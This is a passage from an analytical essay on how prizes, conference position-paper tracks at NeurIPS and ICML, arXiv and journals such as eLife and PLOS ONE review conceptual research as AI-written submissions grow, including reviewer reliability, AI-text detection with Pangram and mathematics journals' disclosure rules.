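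Grant reviewers may agree even less. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications. Ratings of the same application were no more similar than ratings of different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, which probably lowered agreement, because it's harder to agree on small differences between good proposals than to separate good ones from bad. But judges choosing a winner from finalists also have to compare good candidates.

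Organisers can make up for unreliable judges by using more of them. Suppose a rating is the sum of an essay's true merit and a judge's random error. The reliability of the rating, r, is the share of its variance that comes from merit. When k judges rate the same essay, their errors partly cancel, and the average has a reliability of

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

which psychologists call the Spearman–Brown formula. If one judge's rating has a reliability of 0.3, then 30% of the variance comes from merit and 70% from error. With three judges the error variance falls to a third of 70%, or about 23%, and the reliability of the average is 30/(30 + 23), or about 0.56. Five judges give about 0.68, and it takes about ten to reach 0.8.

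If ten judges each read 1,000 entries, they would do 10,000 readings. At two hours a reading, that is a year of full-time work for all ten. At $150 an hour, it would cost $3 million, about 13 times Open Philanthropy's prize fund. A contest could save money by giving each essay one reading, then giving the top quarter nine more. That takes 3,250 readings and costs just under $1 million. But if merit and judges' errors both follow a bell curve, the first cut would eliminate nearly two of the ten best essays.

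Extra judges help only if their errors are independent. If all ten share a blind spot, averaging their ratings won't remove it but will make the panel look more certain than it should. Saad's comment shows why a mixed panel is useful, because a jury of only philosophers who had not read the rationalists might have agreed that a familiar idea was new.

Organisers who can't afford ten judges can still avoid letting small differences in score decide large sums. The ELK contest paid everyone who met a threshold, and the 2024 essay judges divided the money more evenly than they had planned. When ratings are noisy, chance partly decides which of the best entries wins a single large first prize.

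### Machine-written entries

These cost estimates depend on someone being willing to read every entry. Only one of the 90 essays in the 2024 contest was obviously written by a language model alone, but writing an entry has since become much cheaper. If an agent costing $4 an hour, as in the Anthropic study, could write a contest essay in an hour, and the smallest prize were $25,000, as in Open Philanthropy's contest, entering would be profitable on average whenever the chance of winning was better than 1 in 6,250. Open Philanthropy let people submit any number of essays, although nobody could win more than one prize.

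Contests with automatic scoring can handle large numbers of entries. A computer scored the ARC Prize's 15,154 entries, but a panel of judges could not read that many essays. Open essay contests are therefore more vulnerable to mass submissions than contests for checkable work, and AI could make essay contests impractical just when conceptual research needs the support.

The software project curl has already had a similar problem. Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, and in 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws in it. It then started receiving long, plausible reports of flaws that did not exist, many of them written with AI. By 2025 fewer than one report in twenty described a real flaw, and volunteers had to spend time ruling out each false one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments in January 2026. Curl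 still accepts reports, because some people will report a flaw without being paid. Its developers also had an easier task than an essay jury, since they can usually settle whether a flaw exists by examining the code.

With a $50 entry fee, an AI-written essay would cost $54 to enter, so entering would be profitable on average only if its chance of winning a $25,000 prize were better than about 1 in 460. The fee would also deter students and people in poorer countries, so the organisers could refund it to everyone whose essay passed a good-faith screening like Open Philanthropy's. But somebody would still have to read each essay before deciding on the refund, and a $50 fee would not pay for a two-hour reading at $150 an hour. A limit of one entry per person would help more, if the organisers could check identities.

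Every additional entrant in the FQxI system brings three more readings, but entrants who use AI to write their essays can also use it to rate other people's. If they did, the contest would fill up with ratings that nobody had thought about. The expert readers' work would still grow with the number of entries.

Like the Medical Research Council's interviews, an oral defence could expose authors who don't understand their own essays. If three judges spent an hour with each of 24 finalists, the interviews would take 72 hours of judges' time, which is little compared with the time needed for reading. Some authors with good ideas speak badly under pressure or in a second language, so judges would do better to ask how they would answer objections than to reward fluency. Interviews can't shorten the first round because judges have to read the entries to choose the finalists.

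Organisers can avoid most of the reading by refusing open submissions. Clay does this because it expects a plausible solution to one of its problems to be "effectively unmissable" to anyone paying attention. That's reasonable for the Riemann hypothesis, but a new concept from an unknown author is easy to miss. Nominators tend to know established people and are least likely to put forward work on what Dai calls illegible problems. One ELK winner is identified only as "P", and a nomination-only prize could have found P only if a nominator already knew P's work.

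## Separate review tracks at conferences

Prizes mostly reward people who can already afford to write. Machine learning researchers build their careers largely on papers at a few big conferences, so conference rules probably affect more careers than any prize does. A conference can protect conceptual papers by reviewing them in a separate track with its own call for papers. NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) now both have tracks for position papers, which argue for a view or a direction rather than report a new result.

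### What a separate track changes

In the earlier example, conceptual papers dropped from 33 conference places to 9 because reviewers had no common scale for comparing them with checkable papers. A separate track makes that comparison unnecessary. The chairs can ask for arguments in the track's call for papers, recruit reviewers who know how to judge them, and give those reviewers suitable questions, such as whether a paper answers the best objections. If the chairs also fix the number of acceptances in advance, the track becomes a reserve.

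A conference can adopt some of these changes without the others. Reviewers borrowed from the main track may look for experiments out of habit. If the track has no set size, organisers can let it shrink when the programme fills up.

Authors also want to know whether a paper in a separate track will count on their CVs. ICML and NeurIPS publish position papers in the same proceedings as other papers. But ICML requires their titles to begin with "Position:", and *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), the conference's listing in the computer science bibliography dblp, puts them under a separate heading. A hiring committee that counts ICML papers will probably include them, but one that looks more closely will notice the label. Sending committees CVs that differ only in the label would show how much it matters.

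### Older precedents

For more than twenty years, computer scientists have been making room for papers that ordinary reviewers tend to reject. Onward! began in 2002 as a track at OOPSLA, a conference on object-oriented programming, and later became a separate meeting at the same event. It accepts ideas about programming that are well argued but not yet proved, and it has a separate call for essays. A 2017 essay took up a dispute that a benchmark could not settle, defending the old programming language C against calls to abandon it.

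Database researchers Michael Stonebraker, David DeWitt and Jim Gray founded the Conference on Innovative Data Systems Research (CIDR), which first met in 2003, then every two years, and since 2020 every year. It accepts short papers on early, risky system designs, along with provocative opinions. Because CIDR is its own conference, these papers don't compete with a larger track for space. But most of the ideas it accepts are for systems that someone can build and measure within a few years, so its authors find out whether their ideas work sooner than conceptual researchers do.

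The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy changed much less. Since 2010 it has accepted Systematization of Knowledge (SoK) papers, which organise what a field already knows. They don't need new results, but they must offer a new viewpoint, a convincing classification, or evidence for or against a common belief, so a plain survey does not qualify. The same committee reviews them alongside other papers and to the same standard, but judges them on the value of their synthesis. Their titles start with "SoK:", which works the same way as ICML's title prefix. Other security conferences have copied the format.

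All three have survived, which suggests that a community can keep such a space open for a long time. But they were established when a long argument took weeks to write, and that effort limited the number of submissions. ICML and NeurIPS opened their tracks after language models had removed much of that effort.

### What the position tracks admit

ICML created its position paper track in 2024 because many important contributions "do not fit the typical mold of a traditional conference research paper". *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023) includes an argument for or against a research priority as an example of a suitable position, and such an argument is almost by definition strategic research.

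For 2026, ICML asked reviewers to judge papers "primarily on whether they present a compelling position that warrants greater exposure", even if they disagree with it. They considered eight criteria:

- a clearly stated position
- support for it
- significance
- potential for discussion
- treatment of opposing views
- a call to action
- clear writing
- context

The position also had to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives".

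These rules suit strategic research better than conceptual research. A new concept can't be falsified because it isn't true or false, and a paper that only introduces one has no action to call for. A paper defining "eliciting latent knowledge" would have to present its definition as a demand that the field work on the problem, which would have been hard to do with Galois's theory.

Position papers can also be quite checkable. One of ICML's *2026 position papers* (2026) uses tests of 14 models on three benchmarks to argue that software which estimates age from a photograph does not process biometric data. Others need a reviewer's judgement. Jha, Švarc and Bagiński argue that "AI alignment" covers several aims that can conflict, so progress on one may set back another. Diaz-Rodriguez argues that machine learning has split between chasing benchmarks and idealised theory, and neglects ideas.

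Some accepted papers address AI's effects on research. Mo argues that research agents are widening the gap between scientific output and people's ability to check it, and Vaccaro wants researchers to register plans for experiments on AI agents before running them. The list of accepted papers has no subject labels, so anyone calculating the share on this topic would have to sort the papers by hand.

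The tracks are very small compared with their conferences. ICML (2024) reported 75 position papers against more than 2,600 in the main track, and ICML (2025) reported 73 against 3,260, so position papers fell from about 2.8% to 2.2% of the programme. The main track then doubled in 2026, when it accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions (ICML, 2026). To keep its 2024 share, the position track would have needed about 189 papers that year. A fixed number of places protects authors' chances of publishing, but their share of readers' attention still shrinks as the rest of the conference grows.

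### The first year at NeurIPS

NeurIPS opened its position paper track in 2025 and received 657 submissions. *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025) reports that the chairs rejected 140 of them (21%) without review. The main reasons were that the chairs had trouble following the argument, the title did not state the argument, or the format was wrong. People read every submission, and read every rejected one twice.

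The chairs also noticed many "semi-technical" papers, in which authors urged the community to adopt their own method and offered benchmark results as evidence. Relabelling checkable work as a position in this way threatens a reserved track. The chairs caught it because a paper that promotes its own method is fairly easy to recognise, but better-disguised papers would be harder to spot.

After withdrawals and rejections, 496 papers remained in the position track, and NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40, or about 8%. A forum user, root (2025), reported in *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm* that the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, or 24.52%. At that rate, the position track would have accepted about 122. The chairs deliberately kept the number small so they could give each accepted author special presentation formats and help with communicating the argument.

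A low acceptance rate on the conceptual track discourages technical authors from relabelling their papers as conceptual, since they have little reason to trade a one in four chance of acceptance for one in twelve. It also discourages conceptual authors. They can't easily move to the main track, where reviewers expect new results, so they have worse odds than anyone else at the conference.

Authors complained that the track was too exclusive, that they couldn't reply to reviewers, and that decisions came late. The chairs had replaced replies with a survey, partly because research suggested that rebuttals can be biased and expose reviewers to bullying. NeurIPS's *What's Next on the Position Paper Track* (2025) had set 18 September for decisions, but the chairs missed that date. They advised authors to prepare their papers for other conferences while they waited, but some still missed those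 conferences' deadlines.

The delay came from missing reviews. NeurIPS (2026) reported that around 35% of the track's reviewers had been unresponsive. The 496 papers needed at least three reviews each, or at least 1,488 in all, so if the workload was even, the chairs had to replace about 520 reviews. NeurIPS blamed the unfamiliar format, uncertainty about what reviewers should do, and the number of reviewers who dropped out. ICML may face a similar shortage because it exempts position-paper authors from the main track's rule that authors must also review.

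For 2026, NeurIPS made its position paper track more like the rest of the conference. It drew reviewers from a shared pool, partly in response to authors who saw a bias against technical topics. It also brought back discussion between authors and reviewers and planned more consistent acceptance rates across tracks. Reviewers who were late with position papers could have the reviews of their own papers withheld, including papers in the main track.

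NeurIPS also changed its criteria. In 2025, it used almost the same test as ICML, whether a position deserved greater exposure. In 2026, it asked for novelty, rigour and significance, as in its other tracks, but accepted a wider range of methods, including argument from reasoning alone. Authors had to explain in up to 250 words why their paper belonged in the track, and couldn't switch tracks after submitting. These changes should make reviewing more reliable, but they also bring back some of the reviewers whose habits the track was meant to escape. If the odds of acceptance in the two tracks become equal, technical authors will no longer hurt their chances by relabelling their work as position papers.

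### Lower status and weaker papers

In 2025, the NeurIPS position track was three times as selective as the main track, so at least in terms of selection, it doesn't fit critics' expectation that separate tracks will become second-class venues. But selectivity matters to a career only if other people know about it, and an outsider who sees "Position:" in front of a title will probably not know the track's acceptance rate.

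A low rate doesn't show that the accepted papers are good, either, since a track that received only weak submissions could also accept 8% of them. The chairs wrote that they had "a wealth of great papers" and had turned down some with high scores, but they had an obvious interest in saying so. At 8%, reviewers must also choose between good papers, and the NeurIPS experiments described earlier suggest that committees do this badly. A rate nearer 25% would make the choice less arbitrary, but the track would also accept more papers that only just deserve a place.

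A better test would be a blind comparison of accepted and rejected papers several years later, as with reserved grants. Citation counts would be a poor substitute, because a provocative position paper can be cited hundreds of times by people who think it's wrong.

### Machine-written position papers

There is much more evidence for the third worry, that the tracks would fill up with generated opinion. NeurIPS (2026) reported 969 position papers, 47% more than the year before. The chairs had required people to write the final text themselves, using AI only for copy-editing or similar small changes, but let authors use it freely in the underlying research. To check compliance, the chairs ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

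Pangram splits a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-written text. It flags a passage if the probability exceeds 0.75, and the paper's score is the share of passages it flags. The chairs also scored papers from NeurIPS's datasets track and from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability whose papers resemble many position papers.

| Papers | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
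|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The FAccT papers had all passed review, while the NeurIPS papers were submissions, so comparing them exaggerates the gap. Comparing the two NeurIPS tracks is fairer. In 2026, position papers were more than four times as likely as datasets papers to score 90% or more. A datasets paper needs a dataset, which takes some work even with AI, while a position paper needs only text.

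The track's growth may also have come entirely from papers that AI appears to have largely written. The 2025 scores cover 536 of that year's 657 submissions. If the missing papers were similar, about 579 submissions scored below 90% in 2025, compared with about 555 in 2026. Some people may have used AI to express good ideas of their own, but there is no sign in these figures that the new track was drawing out more arguments that people wrote themselves.

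The chairs worried that Pangram might flag a long passage because of a few AI-written sentences, so they repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words. The share of position papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They also tested Pangram on ten passages from FAccT papers that predate ChatGPT, after having a language model edit or rewrite them in various ways. Pangram flagged the clear breaches of the policy and none of the clearly allowed uses, such as proofreading. The chairs admitted that this was a small test.

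Using the stricter analysis, the chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without review. Of these, 77 scored 90% or more. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had something else that counted against them, such as an author who had submitted several single-author papers. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or failed to declare it.

The chairs asked for proof in 123 other cases (12.7%), where the score was between 80% and 90%. Authors had until 15 June to provide a version history from before and after the AI edits and to show that the AI had added no new substance. With three reviews per paper, the 178 rejections saved at least 534 reviews, slightly more than the estimated number that went missing the year before.

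This check tests only whether a person wrote the text, so a bad argument written by a person will pass. The chairs defended the rule by arguing that readers can't tell whether an author has verified AI-written text, so reviewers have to verify it themselves. That justifies asking for human writing even if some good papers suffer. But the strict analysis also misses a lot of AI text. Only seven of ten position papers that ChatGPT wrote as a test scored 90% or more with the shorter passages, and authors can use other tools to disguise AI text.

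If the chairs accepted a quarter of the remaining submissions, the track would have between 167 and 198 papers in 2026, depending on how many authors supplied convincing evidence. That would be at least four times as many as in 2025, which would address much of the complaint about exclusivity.

### arXiv shuts out unreviewed position papers

While conferences were making room for position papers, arXiv was restricting them. Most computer scientists post their work on this free server before any journal or conference has reviewed it. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting position papers and review articles, which survey existing research, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Authors must now send proof of acceptance, and without it moderators will probably reject the paper.

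arXiv gave volume as the reason. Review articles used to be rare and good, but language models have made them among the easiest papers to mass-produce, and many amounted to little more than an "annotated bibliography", according to The Decoder. The complaint was mainly about reviews. Position papers fell under the same rule, though a review that lists other people's work and an essay that argues for a new research agenda have little in common except that neither reports a new result.

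That absence explains why arXiv restricted this category first. Its moderators are volunteers who check whether a paper is plausibly scientific, without time to referee it. An ordinary paper has a theorem, an experiment or some code, which its author can at least be expected to have produced. To judge a position paper, a moderator would have to read the argument and know the field. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) describes the general problem that writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and time, which kept many unreliable papers out. AI has made such papers easier to write without making them much easier to verify.

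Review and position papers were also the easiest category to remove, because they had never been on arXiv's official list of accepted types and moderators had admitted them at their own discretion. arXiv could therefore present the restriction as ending an exception. It continued to accept ordinary research papers as before, including those on the social effects of technology.

Moderators saved time and had an easier decision to make. They could check whether the author had a letter of acceptance, which an assistant could do in seconds, instead of judging whether the argument deserved a place. arXiv left that judgement to conferences that were already short of reviewers.

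Authors could no longer publish quickly or establish a public date for their ideas. Someone who submitted a position paper to NeurIPS by the deadline of 6 May 2026 could expect a decision on 24 September, 141 days later, and a paper on how AI agents are changing research may be out of date by then. About one in sixteen of the 2025 submissions were accepted, so most authors would have had to submit elsewhere and wait again. Ordinary research papers can go on arXiv during review.

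Stanford authors can deposit such papers in the Stanford Digital Repository and get a permanent identifier, but few readers look there for new computer science. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* quotes an academic who said that in computer science, having a complete paper on arXiv can itself confer status. Authors whose papers aren't on arXiv lose some standing as well as readers. Alignment researchers may lose less, since they already publish much of their conceptual work on online forums, as Wentworth and Dai did.

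The rule does not stop every paper. Ma's paper, labeled for the NeurIPS position track, appeared on arXiv in May 2026, months before the conference planned to announce its decisions. Moderators may have treated it as research because it describes a working prototype, or it may have gone to another section. The prototype is a "blueprint", a diagram that links each claim to its evidence, assumptions and definitions so that reviewers can check one link at a time. This could help them judge faster whether a position paper's reasoning is coherent. Ma does not claim that it would help them judge novelty or significance, which are often harder to assess in a position paper.

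In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that people who submit obviously AI-generated work would face a one-year ban, 404 Media reported. By July the rule covered papers containing unchecked output from a language model, and moderators needed "incontrovertible evidence" before suspending anyone, according to CERN Courier (2026). Such evidence includes references to papers that do not exist and leftover comments from the model.

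A penalty for misconduct is fairer to honest authors than a ban on a whole type of paper, because it still allows careful essays. But it catches only careless cheats. A generated opinion piece with real references and no stray comments would pass, and moderators would again have to judge its argument. arXiv would need many more expert readers before it could rely on the new rule and allow unreviewed position papers again.

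## Journals that weigh significance as well as correctness

When arXiv began asking for proof of peer review before posting position papers, it left conferences and journals to judge them. Journal referees judge a paper's soundness and significance, usually in one report, and the editor turns the reports into a single yes or no. In fields with automatic checkers, above all mathematics, AI is making soundness much easier to establish. People still have to judge significance, so journals must decide whether to keep judging it and how to tell readers what they decided.

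### What referees spend their time on

In 2018 the mathematician André Joyal looked forward to proof assistants that would confirm that a submitted proof is correct. The referee would then only have to decide whether the result was interesting, which Joyal thought "a better kind of thing to do". Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, quotes Joyal and argues that much of the discussion between authors and referees is already about whether results are interesting.

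Charles-Albert Lehalle, an applied mathematician at the École Polytechnique, submitted a paper with a co-author on crowded trading in financial markets, and the journal mostly wanted them to split it into theory and application. They refused, partly because the application showed why the theory deserved publication. The main dispute over another paper was whether to write the argument in the language of probability or of differential equations. Nobody questioned the proofs in either case. Lehalle calls an author's choice of problem and angle the paper's "intension". For example, one proof of Pythagoras's theorem cuts up areas and another compares similar triangles, so they draw on different ideas and suggest different next steps.

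Two papers by one author are weak evidence, but *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in economics. In its author's experience, few referees read the proofs in theoretical papers. If that is typical, journals have been certifying correctness less thoroughly than readers assume, and automatic checking would improve on current practice. Referees would still have to do the rest of their job, such as judging whether a result is new and what people contributed to it. Those judgments require separate evidence, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), on AI in formal mathematics.

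However, automatic checking doesn't necessarily give referees more time to judge significance. Suppose a referee needs 30 hours to check a proof and 5 hours to judge its significance, and a journal receives 100 papers a year. Refereeing them takes 3,500 hours, or 500 if every paper arrives with a machine-checked proof. But if AI also raises submissions to 1,000, referees need 5,000 hours, more than before. In this example, automatic checking saves time only if submissions grow less than sevenfold. If they grow more than that, a single editor will probably reject most papers after judging their significance for a few minutes.

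By June 2026, editors were already receiving more AI-written proofs than they could vet, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. One response is to stop judging significance and publish whatever is correct.

### Validity as the only test

Spelda and Stritecky (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, examine what happens when scientists who review and select problems for AI benchmarks ask only whether the problems are valid. Developers use the results to improve their models, so a benchmark changes what it measures. Spelda and Stritecky call this performative feedback.

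Suppose reviewers admit every valid problem to a benchmark, and 900 of the first 1,000 are about algebra because algebra problems are the easiest to write. Developers who train for a high score will improve their models mostly at algebra. More scientists will then use AI for algebra and contribute more algebra problems to the next benchmark, so research shifts towards one subject even though every problem is valid. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that validity is necessary but "does not always support strategic selection". They want reviewers to consider where a problem will steer the models as well as whether it is correct, and they warn of a scientific monoculture otherwise.

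Their main remedy is to favour benchmarks on which a model's score is hard to predict from its scores on existing ones. If a developer can forecast a model's score on an eleventh algebra test from its scores on the first ten, the eleventh adds little. Anyone with the scores can apply this rule. But it only identifies benchmarks that differ from the others, and scores on a set of trick questions could be just as hard to predict as scores on a test of something important. Somebody still has to judge whether a new benchmark measures something that matters.

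The argument also applies to journals because their contents train models. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* points out that AI developers increasingly use mathematical papers and formal libraries as training data. A journal that published every valid formal proof it received would supply the most training material for the subjects easiest to formalise, and the next models would be even better at those subjects.

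### Journals that stopped judging importance

Some journals stopped judging importance long before AI could write papers. The largest experiment is PLOS ONE, which the non-profit Public Library of Science (PLOS) opened in December 2006. It accepts papers in science and medicine if the research is technically sound and the data support the conclusions. Its founders thought that editors' guesses about importance were subjective and that readers could decide what mattered after publication. They also objected to the delays when authors had to submit a good paper to one journal after another until somebody found it exciting.

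*PLOS ONE* published more than 31,000 papers in 2013, about 85 a day and more than any other journal. By the end of the decade it was publishing about half as many a year. Its impact factor, roughly the average number of citations that a journal's papers from the previous two years receive in a year, fell from 4.4 for 2010 to 2.7 for 2019. Competition explains part of the decline in volume. The publisher of *Nature* had started *Scientific Reports*, which also reviewed papers only for soundness, and it overtook *PLOS ONE* around 2017. Its growth shows that authors were still interested in soundness-only journals, but many moved to one with a more prestigious publisher, choosing it for its reputation even though reviewing only for soundness was meant to make reputation irrelevant.

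In machine learning, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has applied a similar policy since 2022. Its reviewers judge whether clear and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. The editors avoid the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", partly so that reviewers can't reject a paper for failing to beat the best score on a benchmark. An author whose claims go beyond the evidence can usually narrow them and have the paper accepted.

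Neither journal has the fixed number of places that hurt conceptual papers so much in the conference example, so a good conceptual paper doesn't compete with a thousand checkable ones. An unfashionable idea can also pass TMLR's interest test more easily than a test of significance, because it only needs a few interested readers.

A soundness test is easiest to apply to papers with data and hardest to apply to an essay that proposes a new way to frame a problem. A TMLR reviewer can check whether an experiment supports a claim, but there is no experiment behind the claim that a concept will prove fruitful, and an author who narrows that claim until the evidence supports it may have little left to say. Publication in a journal that tests only for soundness also doesn't show a hiring committee which papers matter. TMLR has partly moved back toward judging significance, since its editors give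 special certifications to papers they consider outstanding. That looks like a sensible division of labour, because the decision to publish stays generous while a smaller group looks for importance among the papers that pass.

PLOS ONE charges authors a fee, which discourages them from submitting hundreds of machine-written papers. TMLR charges nothing and relies on volunteer reviewers, so it is more likely to be overwhelmed by submissions if agents learn to write papers that make modest claims and fully support them.

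### Two grades and no verdict

eLife, a life sciences journal that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Max Planck Society and the Wellcome Trust founded in 2012, kept significance and dropped the verdict. Michael Eisen, a co-founder of PLOS, was its editor when it introduced the new model in January 2023. Editors still choose which submissions to send for review, and they send only a minority. After that the journal neither accepts nor rejects. It publishes every reviewed paper together with the reviews and a short assessment that uses fixed words for two separate grades.

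The grades for significance are, from lowest to highest, "useful", "valuable", "important", "fundamental" and "landmark". The grades for strength of evidence are "inadequate", "incomplete", "solid", "convincing", "compelling" and "exceptional". Authors may respond, revise the paper for a new assessment, or leave it unchanged. A reader can therefore learn that a paper is important but its evidence is incomplete, which a decision to accept or reject would not show. Much good conceptual work fits that description when it first appears.

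The new model divided the journal's editors, some of whom feared that authors would go elsewhere if acceptance no longer meant anything. eLife still received several thousand submissions a year at first. In October 2024 Clarivate, the company that calculates impact factors, put the journal on hold in its Web of Science database, objecting that eLife published papers whether or not peer review had validated them. eLife chose a partial listing that left out papers with "incomplete" or "inadequate" evidence, and so gave up its impact factor, which was last 6.4. Authors whose universities or funders count impact factors now have a strong reason to avoid the journal.

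Clarivate penalised eLife for publishing papers that its own reviewers thought poorly supported, not for grading significance. A journal that rejected such papers and graded the rest could probably keep its impact factor, but it would then reject important ideas with incomplete evidence, where separate grades for significance and evidence would help most. eLife was also well funded and highly regarded, and few other journals could withstand losing their impact factor.

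eLife's grades are easy to misread. It isn't obvious that "valuable" ranks below "important", or "convincing" below "compelling". In *An empirical appraisal of eLife's assessment vocabulary* (2024), Tom Hardwicke and colleagues asked 301 people with graduate degrees to rate hypothetical studies described in eLife's words. Only 20% rated the significance words in the intended order, and only 15% the evidence words. With plainer phrases that the researchers wrote, the figures were 62% and 67%. The problem is easy to fix, but until a journal fixes it, a committee comparing two candidates may mistake the lower grade for the higher one.

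eLife's evidence scale is also less suited to conceptual papers, because it is designed for experiments. It is unclear what "compelling" evidence for a definition would be. A journal of conceptual work could instead grade how well a paper answers the best objections to it, much as the ELK contest judged its entries.

### Labels for unproved mathematics

Mathematicians had a similar argument in the 1990s, when physicists were giving them deep claims that nobody had proved. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist at Harvard, and Frank Quinn, a topologist at Virginia Tech, published *Theoretical mathematics* in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. They compared speculative mathematics to theoretical physics, and rigorous proof to experiment. They argued that physics prospers with separate theorists and experimenters because everyone knows which is which. In mathematics,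 an author could announce a result with only a sketch of a proof and get the credit. Anyone who later worked out the proof would get little, so work in the area could stop with nobody sure what was true.

Jaffe and Quinn wanted authors to label speculation. Authors would write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof", and include a word such as "theoretical" in the title or abstract. Journals could then publish speculative papers without misleading anybody. Jaffe and Quinn also wanted the community to reserve a major share of the credit for whoever later proved the result rigorously.

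One of their cautionary examples was William Thurston, who had proposed a classification of all three-dimensional spaces, known as geometrisation, and proved large parts of it without publishing a complete account. Thurston replied in 1994 in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, where he wrote that what mathematicians accomplish is "to advance human understanding of mathematics" (quoted in an essay in Boston Review). On this view, counting theorems is the wrong way to measure what mathematicians accomplish, even if speculation is counted too.

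Thurston drew on his own career to support this. As a young man he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He wrote them up in the usual dense style, and within a few years people were leaving the subject. Colleagues told students to stay away because Thurston was solving all its problems. He thought there was plenty left to do, but he had given other mathematicians answers and very little of the thinking behind them. When he turned to geometrisation, he put more effort into lectures, notes and teaching and published fewer finished proofs, and a community grew around the ideas. Grigori Perelman completed the proof of geometrisation in 2002 and 2003, using different methods.

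Thurston described how the field of foliations emptied even though every theorem in it was correct. His account is the closest precedent for what mathematicians feared when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in a day, but it describes one man, and people may have left for other reasons.

The labels proposed in 1993 are more useful now, because a reader who sees "theorem" in a machine-written manuscript needs to know whether anyone has checked it. The proposed rule on credit, which reserved most of it for the prover, would now work badly. Jaffe and Quinn wanted to protect rigorous proof because it was laborious and under-rewarded. If an AI system can produce a proof overnight, the rule would give most of the credit to the companies with the most computing power, and a smaller share to the person who came up with the right conjecture.

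A journal for unproved work already existed when this argument began. David Epstein and Silvio Levy had started *Experimental Mathematics* in 1992 to publish theorems inspired by experiments, conjectures suggested by them, and data supporting significant hypotheses. Mathematicians had always computed examples before finding a proof, but they usually threw the examples away. Such work could be valuable. In the early 1960s, calculations on a Cambridge computer led the number theorists Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer to the conjecture that is now a Millennium Prize problem.

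The journal has survived for more than thirty years, so a venue can publish conjectures without being overwhelmed by crank submissions. The effort involved helped limit submissions, since authors had to write programs and find a pattern worth reporting. AI systems can now generate conjectures and test them on millions of cases, and a program can check the tests. Such a journal stays useful because the word "significant" in its description requires its editors to decide which patterns deserve a proof.

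### What mathematics journals require

Mathematics journals and societies have so far concentrated on disclosure. By late November 2026, Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* required an AI use declaration in every manuscript. If an AI tool contributed an idea or a proof, authors should describe the contribution and say where in the paper it appears. Authors must be human and take full responsibility for correctness and citations. The journal does not ask for a formal proof or limit how many papers an author may submit.

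The London Mathematical Society had similar rules before the proofs of 2026. Its policy *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in November 2025, requires authors to declare any use of AI, including for generating ideas and for constructing or verifying proofs, and to name the tool. It also makes it misconduct for referees or editors to upload a submitted manuscript to an AI tool, so people still judge significance, at least officially. When the Leiden Declaration appeared, the society announced it and pointed readers to this existing policy.

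The American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* records that the society adopted a general statement, dated February 2023, from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in every field. Under the statement, AI cannot be an author, and authors must disclose their use of AI in the "Materials and Methods" section or a similar one. Few mathematics papers have such a section, which suggests that the rule had little to do with mathematics. The International Mathematical Union's publishing committee has endorsed more specific guidance, but in June its list of recommended documents, *Documents produced or endorsed by CoP*, included the Leiden Declaration and no separate rules on AI for journals.

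Disclosure by itself favours neither significance nor checkability. It helps referees look harder at the parts a machine wrote, and a rule like the Annals' lets them see what the authors contributed. But an author can comply by declaring that a model found the theorem, proved it and wrote the paper, without saying why the result matters.

In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026), Axel Boldt, a mathematician at Metropolitan State University in Minnesota, pointed out in August that the profession's norms did not require formalisation or publication of the prompts that produced a result. He wants both from anyone who reports a result obtained with a language model, along with an explanation written by a person. He thinks the extra burden is fair, since these authors have done less work than others, and that it would help protect refereeing from a flood of poor papers. *Mathematical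 Discovery in the Wild* (2026), on AI-guided proofs in one branch of analysis, similarly argues that referees should not have to tidy up unclear machine arguments or find basic gaps that the authors could have found themselves.

Boldt's demand for a human explanation helps journals judge significance more than his other two demands do. He cites the First Proof test of June 2026, in which four AI systems attempted ten research-level problems without human help and blinded experts marked the solutions. Seven problems received at least one acceptable solution, but several referees complained that the systems explained routine steps in exhausting detail and hurried over the new and interesting ones. Having to write the explanation makes an author check whether any step is new and, if so, which one.

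Formalisation favours checkability, and journals could harm conceptual work by requiring it of everyone. Someone proving a theorem about prime numbers can use definitions already in Mathlib, but someone who introduces a new kind of object must first formalise it, then persuade readers that the formal definition captures the idea. The newer the concept, the more work this takes. Boldt avoids most of this problem by asking for formalisation only of results that AI obtained, and by not requiring authors to meet Mathlib's standards, which takes specialised skill. The Leiden group's phrase "when appropriate" leaves journals the same latitude.

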